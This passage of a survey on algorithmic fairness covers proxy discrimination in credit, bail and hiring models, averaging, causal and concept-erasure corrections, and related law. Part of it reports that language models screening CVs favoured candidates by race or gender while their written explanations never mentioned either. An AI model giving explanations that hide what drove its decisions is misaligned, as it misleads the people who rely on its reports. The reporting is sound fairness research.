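| 50% | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |

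The proxy effects in these data are small, although Yang and Dobbie describe them as substantial in such tools. At a release rate of 50%, leaving race out raises the Black share by 5.9 percentage points, and removing the proxy effect adds only another 0.9, or about 1,200 more Black defendants in the sample. Yang and Dobbie put the citywide figure at about 3,500 over the period. The weights on individual inputs also barely changed when race was added to the model. The largest change was for a drunk-driving charge, which lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points without race in the model and by 6.4 with it. All the inputs together explained only 8.5% of the variation in race, so they were weak proxies, much weaker than neighbourhood in the lending example.

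The correction also raised the rate of missed court dates only slightly. With half the defendants released, 8.38% of those released missed a court date when the model left race out, and 8.40% when it averaged over race. Yang and Dobbie estimate that the difference would amount to 76 more missed court dates across the city. The simulation covers only people whom judges had released, because nobody knows whether the others would have appeared.

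The argument for fitting the model to white defendants is that the inputs may be less accurate for Black defendants. If police arrest Black people more readily, a criminal record is weaker evidence of a Black defendant's past conduct, so Yang and Dobbie suggest estimating the weight of a record from a group whose records are more reliable. But the algorithm then applies that weight to the unreliable records too. In their imaginary data, a record raises the risk by 66.6 points among white defendants, compared with 54.1 for both groups together. Using the weight estimated from white defendants for everyone would widen the gap in average predicted risk from 27 points to 33. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that they know of no systematic way to correct mismeasured inputs and that choosing the baseline group is a value judgement.

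The choice of model can matter a great deal for particular defendants. A property charge lowered predicted risk by 1.3 points in the model for both groups and raised it by 2.6 points in the model for white defendants.

### Adjusting the feature before the model sees it

Sharma leaves the fitting procedure alone and changes the proxy itself. A function g, the feature adjuster, takes an applicant's other features and produces a correction, which the lender adds to the proxy:

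adjusted proxy = original proxy + g(other features)

Sharma trains g to minimize the largest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature, plus a penalty on the size of the correction. His local test for proxies uses the same largest share. Because this share jumps whenever someone crosses from one region to another, he replaces it with a smooth approximation during training. The lender needs group records to train g but not to use it.

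On artificial data, three versions of a feature failed the test by reaching its threshold of 0.826, and all three passed after adjustment. Where the feature was strongly predictive, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. In Californian census data, low educational attainment helped predict who had reported "some other race". The largest share was 0.294, just above a threshold of 0.28. One version of the adjuster lowered it to 0.161 and kept 77% of the gain in AUC from including education. Adding enough random noise to lower the share to 0.195 eliminated that gain.

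The adjusted feature passes the test, but the model's scores may not change. The lender gives the final model both the adjusted proxy and the other features. Because g is a fixed function of those other features, a flexible enough model can undo the correction and recover the original proxy exactly.

The bank can see this happen with its two features. Suppose it replaces neighbourhood, N, with N − L. The largest share of group 1 at any value falls from 0.80 to 0.727, so the feature now passes at B = 3, where the threshold is 0.75. But the original score can be written as

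0.357 + 0.152·L + 0.234·N = 0.357 + 0.386·L + 0.234·(N − L)

When the bank refits its model, every applicant gets the same score as before, and the 60-point gap remains. This may help explain why the models in Sharma's experiments kept so much of their accuracy. He measured how much the adjusted feature revealed about the group and how well the final model predicted, but not how much its scores still depended on the proxy.

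### Where averaging fails

Averaging requires a reliable prediction for every combination of features and group, including rare ones. Only 8 of the bank's applicants belong to group 1, have poor records and live outside the favoured neighbourhood. If the bank estimated their 70% repayment rate from those 8 people alone, the standard error would be 16 percentage points. The averaged score for that record and address would have a standard error of about 9 points, nearly as large as the real effect of a good record. The bank could fit a linear model, which also uses data from the other applicants, but only by assuming that each feature has the same effect in both groups. Averaging over several protected attributes at once leaves even fewer applicants in each combination.

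A stronger proxy makes the problem worse. In a regression on neighbourhood and group, a correlation of 0.6 between them multiplies the sampling variance of each coefficient by 1.56, and a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by about 10. If everyone in group 1 lived in the favoured neighbourhood and everyone in group 0 lived elsewhere, the data could not separate the effect of neighbourhood from the effect of group, and the developer would have to guess how to divide the combined effect between them.

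Group cut-offs can cancel a proxy only if it doesn't vary within a group. Averaging fails in that case because the model has no within-group variation to learn from.

Yang and Dobbie report that the legal scholar Talia Gillis raised a problem with flexible models. A lasso regression, which drops inputs to avoid fitting noise, kept race in some training samples and dropped it in others. When the model drops race, the other inputs keep their proxy effects, and there is no race term to average out. Yang and Dobbie reply that the developer can first remove the part of each input that race predicts and give the algorithm only what is left.

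The method also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. In the label-bias example, where the bank's records overstated repayment by 0.2 for favoured addresses, the averaged score is 0.5 + 0.1·L + 0.2·N. The error appears within each group, so averaging leaves it in the score as if it were a real effect of neighbourhood. If the bank makes 100 loans, all go to people with favoured addresses, and the 60-point gap returns.

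Finally, this correction requires a record of the protected attribute. Yang and Dobbie note that American rules generally stop creditors from asking about race. Where they do, the lender must estimate it. If 10% of the group labels were wrong at random, neighbourhood would have a coefficient of 0.111, the same as in the coefficient test, and the payment record would have a coefficient of 0.125. A good record would then count for slightly more than a favoured address, so a bank making 100 loans would choose the same people as with perfect labels. With a slightly higher error rate, applicants with poor records and favoured addresses would again rank ahead of those with good records and other addresses.

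### Which paths from the group to the score are legitimate

Averaging keeps every difference that predicts the outcome within groups, however it arose. Causal methods require the developer to decide which routes from the group to the score are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) proposes one such method for a case where a protected attribute affects both a proxy and another feature, and the proxy also affects that feature. The method aims to produce a score that would stay the same on average if someone intervened to change the proxy.

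For the bank, the feature is the payment record. Suppose that moving someone to the favoured neighbourhood raised their chance of having a good record by β, perhaps because jobs there are steadier. A score w·L + v·N would then change in two ways: directly by v, and through the record by w·β. The two cancel if v = −w·β, which gives

w·(L − β·N)

In the original example, record and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. If that means the address has no effect on the record, β is zero and the causal score ranks people as the averaged score does. If β were 0.2, a record worth 0.1 would require a weight of −0.02 on a favoured address, which would give people from other neighbourhoods some credit for having built a good record in harder circumstances. Averaging would not make this adjustment if the address didn't help predict repayment among people in the same group with the same record.

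Kilbertus and colleagues prove that their procedure removes the proxy's overall influence while still allowing the score to use features that the proxy affects. They assume that the developer knows the causal relationships and that the chosen model type can express them. The bank would have to know β, and it can't tell from its lending data alone whether addresses improve payment records or people with good records move to better areas.

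The procedure also lets the group influence the score by other routes, such as a direct effect on the payment record. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that a fuller treatment would require judging every path that ends in the prediction, and calls this tedious in practice.

Whether the remaining 20-point gap in the lending example is justified depends on one such judgement. If group 0 has fewer good records because its members were less careful with money, the bank can argue that the gap is justified. If earlier lenders charged them more for the same loans, using the payment record lets that treatment affect the new decision. Yang and Dobbie report that Pope and Sydnor sort inputs into socially acceptable, unacceptable and contentious ones. Yang and Dobbie choose not to, because people disagree about which inputs belong in each category.

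Their suggestion for machine learning nonetheless takes a side. Removing the group from each input means measuring an applicant's record against the average for their own group. In the lending example, people with good records would score 0.61 in group 0 and 0.59 in group 1, and people with poor records 0.51 and 0.49. Both groups would average 0.55, so the difference in their payment records would no longer favour either group. But the bank would need to know each applicant's group to calculate the score, and two people with identical records would get different scores if they belonged to different groups. Yang and Dobbie's original algorithm was meant to prevent this.

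## Erasing group information from a model's representation

The bank's model has two inputs, and the bank can see how much weight each one gets. A model that reads CVs or chest X-rays instead computes hundreds or thousands of its own features from the words or pixels, and any combination of them can act as a proxy. Averaging over the group also works poorly when the features reveal the group almost completely. Many developers therefore try to remove information about the group from the features.

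### Representations and probes

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the list it produces for one person is that layer's representation of the person. The last layer makes the prediction. Researchers test whether a representation contains information about a person's group by freezing the network and training a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the group from the representation.

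*Reading Race* (2021) found that models could easily predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical images, although clinical experts cannot. The clues are easier to identify in text. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants, all without names, that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They then asked language models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender.

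One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, identified ethnicity almost perfectly when candidates' languages were listed, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.97. Without the languages, the score fell to 0.13. Gender had no single proxy. The F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, and it rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.98 as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added in turn. An employer could mostly hide ethnicity by deleting the language line, but hiding gender would mean deleting most of what the candidates did outside work.

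As with Lohaus and colleagues' networks, a successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the last layer uses it.

### Training against a probe

One way to remove the group is to train the network and a probe against each other. Write E for the layers that produce the representation, C for the layer that makes the prediction and D for the probe, here called the adversary. The developer solves

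min over E and C, max over D of: prediction loss(C, E) − λ · adversary's loss(D, E)

As in Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, the model is trained against an adversary that tries to predict the group, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the group. This adversary receives every feature available to the last layer, rather than only the final prediction, so successfully hiding the group from it would also prevent any later model built on the same features from using the group.

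Here too, giving the adversary the true outcome changes the target from demographic parity to equalized odds.

This adversary's failure to predict the group from the representation doesn't prove that the group information is gone. A new probe with a different design, trained for longer on the finished representation, may still predict the group.

### The algebra of linear erasure

Linear erasure guarantees that the group is hidden from linear predictors, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, but not from every possible predictor. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes earlier methods that removed one informative direction after another or set up a game between a linear predictor and a projection. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a formula that erases this information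 in one step.

If every feature has the same average in every group, no linear model can predict the group better than a constant guess, and the converse also holds. The first direction has a short proof. For a convex loss, such as squared error or the usual loss of logistic regression, replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group cannot increase the expected loss. If the features have equal averages across groups, so do the linear predictions, so the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictions.

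The eraser therefore has to equalize the averages, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the features:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that covary with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups there is only one such direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features (and can be inverted) and c lists each feature's covariance with the group, the formula becomes

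r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The first bracket is a linear regression's prediction of this person's group, minus the average prediction. LEACE subtracts a multiple of this difference from every feature, using larger multiples for features that covary more with the group. The remaining covariance between the features and the group is c − c · (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c), which is zero.

We can treat the bank's two inputs, payment record (L) and neighbourhood (N), as a very small representation. Their covariances with the group are 0.05 and 0.15. The regression guess is the probability q of belonging to group 1. LEACE subtracts 0.531 · (q − 0.5) from the payment record and 1.593 · (q − 0.5) from the neighbourhood. Both erased features then depend only on L − N/3, which averages one third in each group.

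After LEACE, every linear score computed from the representation has the same average across groups, but approval rates can still differ, as they did under Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint. That constraint equalizes the averages of only one score.

### Nonlinear traces and later layers

The four kinds of applicant still have four different values of L − N/3.

| Record | Neighbourhood | Value after erasure | Probability of group 1 |
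|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Other | 1.00 | 0.273 |
| Good | Favoured | 0.67 | 0.857 |
| Poor | Other | 0.00 | 0.143 |
| Poor | Favoured | −0.33 | 0.727 |

As the value rises, the probability of group 1 goes down, up and down again. No straight line can fit that pattern, but a flexible model can learn that 0.67 and −0.33 mean a favoured address. It would guess the group correctly for 80% of applicants, the same share as before the erasure. If the bank fits such a model to the erased features, it recovers its original scores and the 60-point gap in approvals.

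Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two popular methods for reducing gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The methods greatly reduced the bias as their designers defined it. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover the bias from the distances between words that were supposed to be neutral, and concluded that the methods mostly hid it.

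A large trace of an attribute can remain in an image model's representations after erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four recent image models. They used 85 pairs of facial attributes, with one attribute in each pair to predict and the other to erase. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the attribute was gone. But on new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, and small neural networks between 0.86 and 0.90.

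If a developer erases the group from only one layer of a deep network, the next layer's nonlinear function can turn the remaining trace back into something a linear model can use. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the group at every layer in order, fitting each eraser to the features that result from the earlier erasures. Fitting all the erasers to the original network at once may fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive. They tested the full procedure on parts of speech, not on a protected attribute.

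Other researchers also try to stop nonlinear models from recovering group information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of the features match across groups, not just the average. It reports fairer classifiers with a moderate loss of performance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost with it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers guarantees for a nonlinear method that hold for the whole population under stated conditions, but not necessarily for a finite sample. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear model from recovering the attribute without damaging the data, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

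### What erasure costs when outcomes differ between groups

Even a perfect eraser would have trouble when the groups have different outcome rates. Suppose a linear score computed from the erased features is higher by d, on average, for people who repay than for people who default, and by the same d in both groups. Let πₐ be the share of group a that repays and mₐ the average score of its defaulters. The group's average is mₐ + πₐ · d. Erasure makes the two averages equal, so

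m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀) · d

With the bank's repayment rates of 34% and 76%, a member of group 1 would score 0.42 · d lower, on average, than a member of group 0 with the same outcome. This penalty disappears only if d is zero, which makes the score useless for predicting repayment, or if d differs between the groups. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the outcome and the attribute are associated, erasing the attribute across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal about the outcome or leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same outcome. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in the same way for a single score.

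The next test used a case where the attribute to erase was very strongly associated with the diagnosis. The task was to find collapsed lungs in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs. A tube isn't a protected attribute, but it is a well-known shortcut for models that are supposed to use the lung itself. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

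He and colleagues compared LEACE with their own version, which equalizes the averages only among people with the same diagnosis. All the figures are AUCs.

| Task | Original features | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Find a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Find a tube among people with the same diagnosis, linear model | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
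| Find a tube among people with the same diagnosis, better of two models | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear model's accuracy far more than the second version did, without hiding the tube any better. Accuracy fell mostly for patients who had a tube. The linear model's AUC for distinguishing a collapsed lung with a tube from an image with neither dropped from 0.949 to 0.614, while its AUC for collapsed lungs without a tube dropped only from 0.886 to 0.808. The original model was better at finding collapsed lungs in patients with a tube, but after erasure it was much worse for them than for patients without one. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the two versions differed little.

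A simpler method, which subtracts from each feature the part that the attribute predicts, did worse. It is similar to Yang and Dobbie's suggestion of removing the group from each input. Among people with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than in the original features, raising the AUC by between 0.07 and 0.14. The subtracted average mostly reflects the diagnosis, so subtracting it shifts the features of everyone who has a tube in a way the network can detect.

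The same conflict arises with sex. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment deletes half of the images of women who have the disease. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, this leaves the disease in 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's. By the equation above, if a linear score has the same average and the same d for both sexes, men must score about 0.1 · d lower than women with the same diagnosis.

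Erasure can also discard useful medical information. In a comparison of heart-recording models, *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* reports that adversarial debiasing had the lowest F1 score of the fairness methods, 0.813, and attributes this to the loss of relevant physiological signals. The paper proposes a competing method, which could bias the comparison, but its explanation is plausible because sex and age affect the heart.

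### Biographies

An eraser's guarantee applies to averages over a whole group, not to error rates, as Belrose and colleagues' own fairness test shows. They took short biographies labelled with gender and profession, and used a classifier to predict the profession from the representations of BERT, a language model released in 2018. For each profession they compared the true positive rates of women and men, then combined the gaps into one figure by taking the square root of the average squared gap.

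LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The guarantee still held because the refitted classifier was linear, but it doesn't cover true positive rates within a profession.

The experiment measured a gap in equal opportunity but did not separate reliance on proxies from use of legitimate information. Mentioning a women's college or nursing experience may shift a biography's representation in the same "female" direction, and LEACE removes that direction in both cases.

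### Hiring decisions by language models

Researchers can test a language model more directly by changing only one detail in an application. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 18 models compared each altered CV with an otherwise identical one without such details. Averaged over the models, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. CVs with markers of Chinese men came top most often, and those with Indian and Malay markers tended to do worst.

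Some hobbies may hint at useful skills, so part of the difference may not be proxy dependence. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, for jobs that didn't require a particular language, all four models they tested selected the Chinese-associated CV most often. This measures dependence on the language itself. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that the models penalized a language because of the ethnicity it suggests. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gap, which rose slightly on average to 7.2 points.

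Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared instructions with edits to the model's representations. They took 111 real CVs from the IT sector, gave them names that suggested a race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

With a simple prompt, the warnings kept racial gaps below 2 percentage points in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this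 bias. In one test, Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

For the edit, they ran each model on a separate set of artificial prompts and recorded the average representation for each race and gender. The difference between two averages, after rescaling and shortening to length 1, gives a direction u for each attribute. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' positions along that direction. During the hiring task, they replaced every representation v with

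v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u and the sum runs over race and gender. If the two directions are at right angles, this puts everyone at the midpoint for both attributes. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every word, which leaves later layers less chance to rebuild the attribute. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

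The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In settings without bias, the models' acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Because the CVs were otherwise identical, these gaps measure how much the models' decisions depended on the name. Karvonen and Marks also tested a less explicit proxy by removing the names and adding membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced the gap, even though its directions came from prompts about other people. This suggests that the models were using the colleges as proxies for race, but it isn't conclusive, because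 a college also signals prestige and location, and an edit along the race direction could affect those too.

The edit may not work as well elsewhere. Earlier in 2025, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan removed a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. This cut bias by about half, but the directions carried over poorly to other prompts. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that did carry over between several tasks, but they were used to test how sensitive decisions were to an attribute, not to correct the decisions.

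### Equal decisions with the group still inside

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that Gemma-3-12B's representations contained information about race even though its decisions showed almost no racial gap. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. It approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Yet the length of the average difference between the two sets of representations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

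To test whether this difference could change the model's decisions, they added multiples of it to the middle layers while the model considered 32 approved applications with white names. At 40 times the average difference, the model refused almost all of them. Subtracting the difference for refused applications with Black names produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, approvals for Black names changed the most. Differences between two sets of names from the same race had much less effect.

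On ordinary applications, the paired test shows almost no dependence on the name, which is what matters to an applicant. The edits show how the model would respond to a much stronger signal than any real name supplies. They are a reason to retest the model after any change to its prompt or training, as Karvonen and Marks's result with company descriptions also suggests. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a hiring task, with no significant gaps in hiring rates between groups but differences between the groups inside the models.

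### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a correction still works when the population changes. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together) and six training methods, including some that train an adversary on the representation. They measured how much more often a model missed disease in one group than in another, which is a gap in equal opportunity.

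Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients over 80 and those under 40 was about 20 points. Adversarial training and a method that gives more weight to the worst-served group could close this gap while keeping the AUC similar. But when the task was recognizing a healthy X-ray, models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

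Yang and colleagues inferred that the models were using demographic shortcuts but did not measure this directly. They trained a probe on each model to read patients' attributes, and found that models where the probe was more accurate had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing healthy X-rays and 0.59 for sex in finding collapsed lungs. Something else could cause both the higher probe accuracy and the larger gaps, such as a training setting that makes a model learn more about everything. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out that researchers have had little direct evidence that a model uses an attribute just because it contains it.

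Removing the attribute and measuring how the gap changes provides stronger evidence. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the representations of three networks, then trained new diagnostic models on the erased representations. Age groups then differed less in how often the models classified sick patients as healthy. This doesn't isolate proxy dependence, because older patients have different diseases, and erasing age also removes some information about those diseases.

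*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* studied a model that uses pathology reports to predict where a cancer began. The researchers deleted the few features that helped to predict both the site and the patient's race. F1 scores for White, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, so those features had contributed little to any difference between the groups.

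Yang and colleagues then tested their Boston models on X-rays from elsewhere, including California, Spain and Vietnam. The most accurate models in Boston were usually the most accurate on the new data, but fairness often did not carry over. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to negative values such as −0.50. It was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in three more. In the five negative cases, a hospital that picked the model with the smallest Boston gap would tend to get one of the less fair models.

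The reason is that a new population can affect one group more than another. In a test in the opposite direction, a model trained on Californian X-rays misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The correction in California could not have removed this gap, because the gap did not exist there.

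Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training on the representation did best of the six methods. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, which is impossible with only 42 results, so they presumably counted resampled data as independent observations. Erasure still did better on average, but the evidence is much weaker than those p-values suggest.

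If an attribute predicts disease in one hospital only because of who goes there, a model that doesn't use it avoids relying on a correlation that may not hold in another hospital. Where the attribute affects the disease itself, as sex does for breast cancer, Yang and colleagues advise against removing it entirely and suggest matching the model's dependence on it to the true effect. To do this, a developer would have to know the true effect, which can't be determined by fitting an eraser to one hospital's records.

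## What the law allows at each point

Developers can follow Yang and colleagues' advice to match a model's use of an attribute to its true effect only if the law lets them use the attribute. American lenders and employers usually can't consider race or sex when deciding on an applicant, which rules out some of the corrections that work best in theory. Whether the other corrections are lawful depends mostly on when and why the developer uses group membership.

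### Treatment and impact

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as when a lender requires a higher score from men than from women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason, even if no one intended the harm. Hellman explains that a decision-maker can justify disparate impact much more easily than disparate treatment.

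European law calls the first kind direct discrimination. The second roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Hellman notes that other countries distinguish the two kinds less sharply than the United States does.

A disparate-impact case normally has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice affects groups unequally, and the lender answers that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that meets the same need with a smaller disparity. Plaintiffs often lose without one, according to *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024).

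The first step doesn't require anyone to find a proxy. In the lending example, the bank's 60-point gap in approval rates would be enough to start a case even if it came entirely from payment records. Whether the model relies on a proxy matters at the second step, because a lender will struggle to defend an input that predicts repayment only by indicating the applicant's group.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

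The main federal statute on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which regulators apply through a rule called Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Under its official commentary, a practice with unequal effects could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with less unequal effects.

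In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the effects test from Regulation B. The CFPB argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Supreme Court has looked for language about effects before reading disparate impact into a statute. The federal employment law bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act bans making a home "otherwise unavailable". But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes.

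Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and named the Supreme Court's leading disparate-impact case as a guide. They also noted that ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intent comes in degrees and that a committee report can't add to the words of a statute. Few appeals courts have considered whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two have assumed that it does and two have held that it does, without analysing the text closely.

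The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Theirs was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

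Other agencies have done the same. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). But agencies can't repeal statutes or overturn Supreme Court decisions. The Court has held that both the employment law and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allow disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs can still bring them. Many states have similar laws.

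### Separate cut-offs for each group

The ban on disparate treatment is unaffected by these changes, and it is the main obstacle to group cut-offs.

The most explicit rule applies to employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the US federal law on employment discrimination, to bar them from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This banned a practice from the 1980s, when many public employment offices in the United States reported aptitude-test results as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. An employer who hired everyone above the 70th percentile would therefore take about the same share of each group, as group cut-offs for demographic parity do.

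That wording covers almost everything that standard post-processing does, including recalibrating scores group by group and choosing randomly between cut-offs. It doesn't cover age or disability. Courts have also allowed some differences between the sexes in physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could require more push-ups of male trainees than of female ones if both standards were equally demanding. The court relied on physical differences between the sexes, so the decision is of little use to an employer who wants to correct a CV score. It is less clear whether a machine-learned CV score counts as an employment-related test, but the general ban on disparate treatment would apply either way.

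ECOA has no special clause on cut-offs, but a separate threshold for each race is disparate treatment under its general ban on discrimination. Hardt and colleagues' thresholds for American credit scores therefore show what parity would cost a lender, but a lender could not simply adopt them. Age is a partial exception, because the statute lets lenders consider it in a scoring system that is demonstrably and statistically sound.

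Lenders have had one lawful way to treat groups differently, the special purpose credit programmes that ECOA allows. Regulation B let a company run one for people who would probably be refused credit, or offered worse terms, under its usual standards, and the company could require members to have a characteristic in common, such as race. Rouzer writes that the 2026 rule prohibits some types of these programmes. Volkova (2026), in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, reports that seven federal agencies withdrew guidance in August that had encouraged lenders to offer them.

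EU law permits some positive action, but the Court of Justice has been wary of automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that always promoted the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified and women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because the employer had to assess each candidate and could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. A fixed cut-off for each group is closer to the *Kalanke* rule, and goes further because it can favour someone with a lower score.

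### Using the group only in training

Parity-constrained training, averaging and erasure can all use group records to fit a model that then scores everyone by the same formula, so two people with identical files get the same score whatever their race. Legal scholars disagree about whether this is enough to avoid disparate treatment. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, cites Pauline Kim's argument that some ways of debiasing a model do not discriminate and need no special justification. Jason Bent argues that race-aware debiasing needs the same justification as affirmative action, and Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may count as intentional discrimination.

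Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

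Training a model is more like designing a test, while adjusting the model's scores afterwards is more like discarding results that people have already earned, so the analogy favours in-model debiasing. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can tune a training constraint to produce almost any approval rates, which an employer writing exam questions cannot do.

Averaging is easier to defend than a parity constraint because it sets no target for the groups' results. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that mainstream legal opinion holds that using race in an algorithm may be unconstitutional. They argue that their two algorithms still respect equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that binds governments, because no defendant's score depends on their own race. Courts do not appear to have ruled on either algorithm.

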